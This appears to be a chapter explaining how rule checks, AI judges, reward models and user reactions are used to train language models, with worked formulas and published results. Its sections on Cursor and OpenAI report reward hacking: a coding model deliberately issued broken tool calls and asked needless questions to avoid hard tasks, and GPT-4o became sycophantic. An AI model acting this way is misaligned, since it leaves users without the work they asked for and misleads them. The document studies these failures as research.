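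The first stage can also be a group of small programs, as in *Codifying the Judge* (2026), where an LLM judge takes over if the programs give conflicting verdicts or none. But routing saves little when the first scorer is weak. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that, on a test of instruction following, a small open model used as the first judge had to send 80 per cent of the items to the next judge to come within a point of Claude Opus, compared with 10 per cent when JEV was the first judge. With the small model, choosing which items to send by confidence was still 1.5 to 5 points more accurate than sending the same number at random.

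Sending items to a stronger judge also doesn't correct mistakes that both judges make. Li and colleagues found that when JEV was completely confident, it and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but 2 of 2,332 items. Sending those items to GPT-6 would have changed almost nothing, so the shop still needs people to review a random sample of its judge's most confident verdicts.

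## Which scores update the model, and how?

The live scores in the shop's quality report don't change the assistant until someone acts on them. Rule checks, LLM judges and reward models can all supply rewards for training, and human choices can update a model without a reward model. A score that is never used in training can still affect a model through the decisions people base on it.

### Scores that guide decisions

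The shop might train two versions of its assistant on different sets of conversations, score both on 1,000 test messages and keep the better one. Neither version is trained on the scores, but they determine which set of conversations shapes the assistant customers use. The shop can also use scores to choose between two prompts, which changes the assistant's behaviour without changing its weights.

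AI laboratories do this on a large scale. Lambert describes how they choose a few important evaluations and adjust their data and methods to raise the results. He thinks better evaluations help mainly by reducing noise when a laboratory compares training runs. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, found that most of their evaluations had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even with the same evaluation set-up. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two versions' scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a one-point lead could easily be luck.

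Human raters work well for choosing which version to release, because that decision can wait a few days. However, a developer who makes many choices with the same test gradually selects for whatever the test scores too highly, and needs a new test to find out whether the model has really improved.

Developers can also use scores to select training examples. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a scorer picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate them. The update uses only the selected answers, not their scores.

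Four routes bring scores or choices directly into the update:

| Route | What the update uses | Whose standard reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | A rule check's score for each new answer | The people who wrote the reference answers or tests |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | A reward model's score for each new reply | The raters and the authors of their guidelines |
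| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Stored preference pairs | Whoever labelled the pairs, whether people or a judge |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | A judge's score for each new reply, or the score of a reward model trained on a judge's choices | The author of the judge's prompt, and the people whose preferences shaped the judge |

### Rule checks as rewards

In RLVR, the policy writes several answers to a question and a rule check scores them. Many developers then use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older algorithm PPO trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares each answer with the average of its group:

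A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward for answer i, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A<sub>i</sub> is the answer's advantage, which determines the direction and strength of the update. If four answers have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The two correct answers each have an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the two wrong ones each have an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The update therefore makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

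Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the first answer reached the right result through a false step, the update reinforces the false step too.

If all four answers in a group are right, or all four are wrong, the group provides no training signal because no answer differs from the average. If only one is right, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a rare success has a larger effect. Some researchers leave out the division by the standard deviation because it also gives extra weight to questions the policy nearly always gets right. The single success then gets only +0.75. Lambert warns that omitting the division may weaken the signal from the hardest questions, where a few correct answers are especially informative.

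*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero. The model learned from two equally weighted rule checks, one for a correct result and one for the required format. At each training step, it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, the rules scored about 5.3 million answers to roughly 208,000 different questions. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. People contributed only the questions, reference answers and tests, and nobody rated the model's answers.

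A rule-based reward can also be more detailed than pass or fail. For assistants that use tools, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a reward based on the share of required criteria that an attempt meets. If the assistant causes a side effect that nobody asked for, the reward becomes

0.25 × c − 0.25

where c is that share. An assistant that met every criterion for the tablet refund but also cancelled another order would get 0, and one that met none would get −0.25. Trying to reach the software behind the simulated shop also earns −0.25.

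### Why people can't score every batch

R1-Zero's training produced answers in sets of 8,192. At two minutes per answer, people would need 273 hours to rate one set, and the training used 650 sets. Rating them all would take about 177,000 hours and cost $5.3 million at $1 per rating. Two minutes is optimistic, since an answer could run to more than 30,000 tokens.

Hiring more raters would shorten the wait for each set of answers, but they couldn't work ahead because the policy generates each set only after training on the previous one. Expensive processors would sit idle during each wait. An LLM judge can keep up with the policy. At November 2026 prices for a short label, 5.3 million single ratings would cost about $1,600 with Claude Haiku 5.5 or $128,000 with Claude Fable 5.2.

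People can still supply reference answers, rubrics and preference pairs before the loop starts, or label new pairs between rounds of training.

### Human pairs with a reward model

In RLHF, human preferences train a reward model, which then scores the policy's new replies. The algorithm that updates the policy is a separate choice. GRPO, for example, can use a reward model's scores as easily as a rule's.

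Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

adjusted reward = r − β × ln(π(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes reply y to prompt x, π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model's probability for the same reply, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a reply scores 2.3 and the policy is now 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model was, a β of 0.1 gives

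2.3 − 0.1 × ln(20) = 2.3 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 2.0

If it were 20,000 times as likely, the adjusted reward would be 1.3. The average of the logarithm over the policy's replies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that the penalty discourages the policy from exploiting faults in the reward model.

The number of human labels doesn't have to grow with the number of replies scored in training. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected human comparisons of replies to 33,000 prompts. The trained reward model then scored the policy's replies to 31,000 prompts without further human ratings. The policy therefore learned from these human comparisons only through the reward model's predictions, including any mistaken ones.

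### Human pairs without a reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(chosen) / π<sub>ref</sub>(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π<sub>ref</sub>(rejected))])

This loss has the same form as the loss for a reward model, but the policy's change in probability replaces the score. Before training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so the expression in square brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If an update doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one, the expression becomes ln 2 + ln 2, or 1.39. With a β of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

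DPO uses no separate model to score replies, although *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) groups it with RLHF as tuning against a learned judge. The policy also doesn't write new replies during training, so training on 50,000 pairs uses 50,000 labels, and raters can take as long as they need.

The disadvantage is that the policy learns only from stored replies, which may not contain the mistakes it makes now. Developers can reduce the mismatch by having their own model write the replies first. The research institute Ai2 trained its open model Tülu 3 on about a million pairs of such replies. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning still tends to give better results than simpler methods such as DPO, though it needs far more infrastructure and nobody fully understands why it helps so much.

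### Preferences from an AI judge

RLAIF began with Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. A language model received a prompt, two replies and a principle from a written list, and chose the reply that followed the principle better. Its choices became preference pairs for training a reward model. Anthropic combined these pairs with human preferences, so the experiment didn't show whether AI labels could replace human ones.

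Lee and colleagues tested this with Google's PaLM 2 models. They took existing collections of paired replies with human labels and had the largest PaLM 2 label the same pairs. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels, and used each to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2. Human evaluators judged the results:

| Result | Trained with AI labels | Trained with human labels |
|---|---|---|
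| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the AI-trained model's summaries 50 per cent of the time and its helpful replies 52 per cent of the time, neither significantly different from an even split. The models are now very old, and the study covered only three fairly simple tasks. On a fourth dataset, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement once the researchers corrected for reply length. The experiment shows only that AI labels could match human ones on some tasks.

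Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. A judge scored each new reply from 1 to 10 during training, and that score was the reward. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74 per cent of the time, even though the judge was the smallest PaLM 2. They also preferred them 60 per cent of the time to summaries from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from a labeller of the same size. This method has no reward model to go out of date, but it needs a call to the judge for every reply.

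### Mixing human and AI preferences

Lee and colleagues combined human and AI labels and did no better than with human labels alone. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) had more success by directing human effort to the pairs that the AI had probably mislabelled.

GPT-4o first labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. If the reward model's scores contradicted a label or were close for the two replies, the label was more likely to be wrong. The researchers replaced some of these labels with human ones, removed other doubtful pairs and retrained the reward model, repeating the process several times. They then used the final reward model to relabel the whole dataset and trained a policy on it with DPO. The method needed human labels for only 6 per cent of the pairs in a dialogue dataset and 7 per cent in a summary dataset. The table shows how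 often an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred each policy's output to the starting model's.

| Labels used for training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for suspect pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

AI labels alone were nearly as good as human labels for summaries but gave no improvement in dialogue, where Lee and colleagues had found AI and human labels equally good. The studies used different labelling models, training methods and evaluators, so it isn't clear why their dialogue results differ.

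The small share of human labels made a large difference only because the researchers also repeated those labels in the training data and removed doubtful pairs. On the dialogue data, the reward model initially agreed with held-out human labels 75.0 per cent of the time. Agreement was 75.7 per cent after five rounds with no human labels, 75.8 per cent with human labels but neither of those steps, and 87.7 per cent with human labels and both steps.

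The mixture also beat human labels alone, which Xu and colleagues attribute to removing noisy pairs. A fully human dataset might therefore do as well after similar cleaning. The win rates came from an LLM judge, so people might not prefer the same policies.

### Rubrics as rewards

A judge that gives the reward directly can work from a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have the judge mark each criterion as met (1) or not met (0) and calculate

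reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

A rubric for the tablet refund might give a weight of 1.0 to stating that the money will go to a gift card, 0.7 to explaining why, and 0.3 to a considerate tone. A reply that meets the first and third criteria earns 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. If the rubric has a single criterion that a program can check, the reward is the same as in ordinary RLVR.

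Some rubrics also have negative weights. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, these lower the numerator but don't enter the denominator. If a false promise had a weight of −1.0, the same reply with such a promise would score 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15.

Gunjal and colleagues also let the judge read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better overall. They tested this version with GRPO on 3,500 medical prompts, with 16 answers to each, so one pass through the prompts needed 56,000 scores. They measured the trained policies on 1,000 other prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics.

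| What the judge received during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The prompt and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The reference answer alone added 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about what a good answer should contain, and the rubric made that information more useful. Using the same general criteria for every prompt did worse than using prompt-specific rubrics, because the general criteria missed the requirements of individual questions.

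GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded free-text answers in the main evaluation, so the policies may partly have learned to write answers that it scores highly. But in a separate experiment on science questions, rubric training also improved multiple-choice results by up to 7 per cent relative to training on a judge's plain scores. The judge's biases can't explain that gain, because multiple-choice questions have fixed answers.

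Rubrics can also supplement rule checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which rules scored problems with definite answers and rubrics scored open-ended questions. The combination did better than either alone. The survey also cites rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### How developers combine the routes

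Published recipes usually combine several training methods. Tülu 3 used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, then a million preference pairs for DPO, and finally about 10,000 prompts for RLVR.

DeepSeek first trained an early version of R1 mainly with rule-based rewards, then used rejection sampling to help build a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples. A last round of reinforcement learning used rules for reasoning tasks and reward models for general requests. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies labelled by another DeepSeek model, which judged each pair four times with the replies in random order. This process resembled RLHF, with an AI judge in place of human raters. A separate safety model was trained on replies to 106,000 prompts, with each reply marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines. DeepSeek used the preference-based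 rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

Another rule rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept the rule because people find such reasoning easier to read. Rules can therefore be used to train a model on a human preference if someone can express that preference as a calculation.

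NVIDIA's models rely more on human preference data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model trained on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety examples and public votes between chatbots. NVIDIA trained the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) first with RLVR on many kinds of task, then with reinforcement learning on software engineering, and finally with RLHF to improve instruction following and overall conversation quality.

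Later training stages can damage what a model learned earlier. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that RLHF on a mix of replies written with and without reasoning first harmed instruction following so much that the model couldn't fully recover its gains from RLVR. NVIDIA therefore limited RLHF to replies with reasoning. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on many tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in separate stages. NVIDIA still trained Nemotron 3 Super on software engineering separately, because those tasks take much longer to run and would have slowed down the rest.

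Some newer recipes train a specialist model for each skill and combine the specialists into one final model. Lambert calls this multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and reports that Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. The final model writes its own replies, and each update moves the probability it gives every token closer to the probability the relevant specialist gives. The rewards used to train the specialists therefore affect the final model only through the specialists' probabilities.

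*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes one such teacher, trained mainly with RLHF to match human preferences in conversation. Its generative reward model compares each new reply with a fixed reply from Gemma 4, another company's model, and averages its scores on several rubrics to produce the reward. Scoring eight replies this way takes eight comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

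## Can the reactions of real users train the model directly?

Companies already train models on user reactions, and the results depend heavily on which reaction they reward. A thumbs-up, a choice between two replies or a decision to keep an edit is a human rating from someone who needed the answer. It costs the developer almost nothing once the software can record it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab, the autocomplete feature of the code editor Cursor, handles over 400 million requests a day. Even if only one request in a hundred led to a suggestion for the user to accept or reject, Cursor would collect four million ratings a day, which would cost $4 million if it paid raters $1 for each.

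But users can only react to what they know at the time. The tablet customer may give a thumbs-down to a correct reply because it is bad news, and a thumbs-up to a false promise because they won't find out it is false for days.

### What each reaction records

| Reaction | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, or a heart | A reply pleased or annoyed someone enough to make them click | Nearly all other users, and faults the user hasn't noticed |
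| Choice between two replies | Which reply the user preferred on a quick reading | Users who skip the question, and cases where both replies are wrong |
| Edit kept | The model's code is still in the project some time later | Faults nobody has found yet, and requests that produced no edit |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | The user saw a problem and thought it worth another message | Users who give up or fix the problem themselves |
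| Continuing or returning | The user came back | The reason, and satisfied users who have no need to return |

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that only about 0.1 per cent of messages from Meta's AI assistant received a heart reaction from users. Hearts were most common in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bonded with the assistant, and users often gave one as they said goodbye.

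People who click also differ from people who don't. Suppose the shop's assistant sends 100,000 replies, and 90 per cent of them satisfy the customer. If 0.1 per cent of satisfied customers click thumbs-up and 1 per cent of dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the shop gets 90 positive and 100 negative clicks, an approval rate of 47 per cent. The shop can use this rate to compare two versions of the assistant, but only if both versions make customers equally inclined to click.

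Side-by-side choices avoid some of these problems but can be very noisy. Lambert's *Preference Data* shows an example in which he was asked to choose between two ChatGPT replies with almost the same content.

Some dissatisfaction never reaches the developer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, points out that someone who acts on an assistant's advice and later regrets it may never return to say so. It also found that users gave higher approval to conversations in which Claude was more likely to distort their beliefs or take over their decisions.

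### Hearts as a reward

Han and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a single reply would get a heart. Its average score was a good forecast of how many hearts a new version of the assistant would get. Across ten earlier versions, none trained to earn hearts, the score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

They then used the classifier as a reward, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A live test compared three policies, with at least a million prompts for each:

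| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because satisfied users clicked at the end of a conversation. The policy therefore learned to say goodbye. With the highest weight, it sometimes did so in reply after reply to a user who had typed gibberish. Both policies trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

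Users click so rarely that small effects are hard to measure, even with this much traffic. A million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts, so the 95 per cent interval for the 9.7 per cent gain runs from 0.7 to 18.7 per cent.

Another Meta team decided against using such signals directly in reinforcement learning. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers to predict a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue within ten minutes, and found several faults:

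- Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, but did so for the final answer, so the classifier favoured long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-up came at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could score the activity instead of the reply.
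- The classifiers gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues therefore took the main reward from trained annotators' preferences and used these classifiers only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies in rejection sampling. User traffic was still very valuable as a source of prompts, a use that does not require rewarding users' reactions. In a live test, users engaged 10.6 per cent more deeply with a model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations than with one trained on prompts from earlier versions.

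### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor rewards what users do with the model's code. For Tab, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if the chance that the user accepts it is above 25 per cent, so the model learns to show nothing when the chance is lower. The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other parts of the code. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. With the same number of requests, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer.

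In March 2026 the company described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Developers usually train such models in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that a computer is easy to simulate but the person directing the work is not, so they train on real sessions instead. Each cycle has five steps:

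1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of the model, over billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor's software converts those responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates new weights from the rewards.
4. The updated model takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users, and the cycle starts again.

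A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the model version being updated. Jackson and colleagues say that user rewards are noisy even with this recent data and require large batches. Older data would also increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared the method's results with the previous model in a live test of Composer 1.5:

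| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit remains in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

The gains are modest, and the company gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. Users may have been happier partly because the model was faster.

Jackson and colleagues report two failures in which the model gained by avoiding tasks it might get wrong. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read files or run programs. Cursor had discarded any example with an invalid call, and the model learned to issue a broken call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a successful attempt earns 1, a failed one earns −1, and a hard task has a 20 per cent chance of success. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call brings no penalty. Training makes honest attempts at such tasks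 less likely, so broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, so that each earns −1, which is worse than the −0.6 average for an honest attempt.

In the second failure, the model put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged the model from asking more, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Staff noticed and changed the reward function to stop the decline.

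A reward of zero for doing nothing works for Tab because the user can keep typing. A Composer user has asked for work, so leaving it undone is a failure. Neither Cursor's reward nor Meta's thumbs-up classifier measured whether a clarifying question was necessary. Cursor's reward gave the model too much incentive to ask, while Meta's classifier scored such questions too low.

### Do real users expose cheating faster?

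Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that real-time training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward calculation may contain a weakness. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, and there is nothing outside the benchmark to expose the problem. Real users object when the model doesn't do the work they need, so they effectively report each exploit as a bug.

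This is plausible for faults that users notice quickly, and Cursor says it usually receives feedback within an hour of an edit. It is much less convincing for a security flaw that someone discovers months later. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which was untrue in both reported failures. Cursor's staff caught the second one by watching how often the model made edits, which they could also monitor in a simulation, and paying customers were using the faulty model in the meantime.

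Cursor is also reporting on its own product and chose which failures to describe. It doesn't compare how long similar exploits last in real-time and simulated training, so its claim about speed is untested.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

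OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It hasn't published the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.8 points higher. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.2 and the primary reward 0.8, the candid reply leads by

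0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering reply leads by 0.08, although neither signal has changed its mind about either reply.

Before release, the update generally did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

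The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss that problem.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained publicly about absurd flattery, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, and that those updates included the version OpenAI restored.

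Real users exposed the fault within days, as Cursor's argument would predict, but they did so through public complaints. The thumbs reward and the live test had both favoured the model. One flattering reply can be pleasant even if a week of them is tiresome or harmful. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

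According to the New York Times investigation, OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in its own account, writing that each change had looked beneficial alone and may have contributed to the result, and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. No published experiment adds the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the effect came from the thumbs reward.

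OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when live tests look good. It also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other offline and live tests;
- give more weight to expert testers' judgement;
- let some volunteers try certain updates before release;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations;
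- base its use of feedback more heavily on long-term satisfaction.

It did not promise to stop using thumbs data, which it still considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

### Ratings and expectations

User ratings also depend on what people expect. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six models to create an image, write a message and invent humorous acronyms. Before starting, each person read a page describing either the model they would use or a stronger or weaker one from the same company. Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close.

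The quality of the finished work depended on the model people actually used, and how the model was described had no significant effect on it. But the quality of a person's work did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. That change was more closely related to whether the model had met their expectations. For opinions of usefulness and ease of use, the standardised coefficient (where 0 means no relationship) was −0.01 for work quality and 0.47 for met expectations. For perceived intelligence, the coefficients were 0.11 and 0.50.

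These numbers probably overstate the contrast. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30, the same level at which the raters' scores correlated with one another. Such a noisy measure of quality would hide part of any real relationship. Expectations and opinions were also both self-reported, which tends to make them correlate. And the study measured general impressions after one session, not clicks on individual replies.

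If a shop advertises a "smarter" assistant, customers' expectations could change its ratings even if the replies are no different. If the shop assigns customers to the old and new versions at random without telling them which they have, expectations should be about equal in both groups. Expectations can also affect behaviour. On the acronym task, people who expected a stronger model sent more messages, with shorter gaps between them, so a count of follow-ups may also partly measure the effect of advertising.

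### Which reactions are safer to train on?

The safer signals record what happened to the work after the user had a chance to test it. An edit that is still in the code a week later is better evidence than a click on "accept", and both are better than a heart reaction. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company originally tried to maximise the acceptance rate for Copilot, its coding assistant, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters remain in the code. That measure could favour long suggestions, which is one reason to combine several measures. GitHub uses these figures in live tests before a release, and describes separate training rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness.

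Kept edits are also an imperfect signal, since people keep bad code they haven't read. They are unsafe as the only reward because a model can learn to avoid tasks, as Composer did by asking clarifying questions. A developer who rewards kept edits should count avoided tasks as failures and monitor how often the model attempts the work.

Thumbs, hearts and return visits are riskier because a model can raise all three by being pleasant. They are better used to find replies for people to inspect, or to rank candidates that have already passed a check based on another signal. If a developer does include them in the reward, the Meta experiment supports a small weight, although even a weight of 0.1 nearly tripled the share of replies that contained a goodbye.

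A reasonable signal for the shop would be whether the refund arrived correctly and the customer didn't have to write again about the same return within two weeks. This test would catch false promises without necessarily penalizing polite refusals. But at Cursor's pace, the shop would have updated its assistant about 67 times before the first result came in. It would therefore need a faster signal for the updates themselves, and could use this one to check releases or train a reward model.

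## What happens to a score when a model is trained to raise it?

A wrong score in a quality report only misstates how good the shop's assistant is, but in training it changes what the assistant writes next, and the scorer then has to judge the new replies. If the model can learn to write the kind of reply that the scorer gets wrong, an error that affects one reply in a hundred at the start can affect nearly all of them by the end.

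### One wrong score among four answers

In the earlier GRPO example, a rule check gave four answers rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Suppose the check wrongly rejects the last answer, which is written as 0.5 where the reference has 1/2. The rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The table shows the resulting advantages and those for the opposite mistake, wrongly accepting the second answer.

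| Answer | No mistake | Fourth answer wrongly rejected | Second answer wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | +1 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| 2 (wrong) | −1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 3 (wrong) | −1 | −0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 (right) | +1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |

The false negative pushes the model away from a right answer as strongly as from the two wrong ones, and the false positive raises the probability of a wrong answer by as much as that of the right ones.

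The long-term effect depends on whether the check repeats its mistake. If it normally accepts 0.5 and rejected it by chance, training on other groups will reverse the effect. If it always rejects 0.5, the model learns to write 1/2, which takes some training time but does little lasting harm. A check that always accepts the same kind of wrong answer is more dangerous, because the model learns to give that kind of answer.

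### How far do random errors slow learning?

Errors are random if their probability depends only on whether an answer is right, and not on anything else about it. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong answer earns the false positive rate. The difference between the two is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0. The maths rule that Gupta and Joshi cite, mentioned earlier, had 10.4 per cent false negatives and no false positives on the competition problems of MATH-500. An LLM verifier had 16.2 per cent false negatives and 33.6 per cent false positives on the same set:

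rule: J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 ≈ 0.90

LLM verifier: J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 ≈ 0.50

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is J/σ. If half of a model's answers are right, the gap is 2 with a perfect checker, 1.80 with the rule and 1.02 with the LLM verifier. The LLM verifier's errors remove about half of the learning signal.

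Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to work out how p, the probability of a wrong answer, changes during training:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards zero and the model ends up right. If J is negative, p rises until the model is always wrong. The size of J affects only the speed. The researchers' experiments with a small model that wrote Python code showed the predicted change of direction at J = 0. The equation also gives no learning at p = 1, because a model that never finds a right answer has no right answers to reinforce.

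Other experiments also show that models can learn from very noisy rewards. Flipping a share of the rewards reduces J by twice that share, so flipping 40 per cent leaves a J of 0.2. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, while training with clean rewards brought it to 75.9 per cent. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports that a coding model scored within about 1 percentage point of its clean-training result at noise rates up to 20 per cent, and within about 2 points at 30 per cent.

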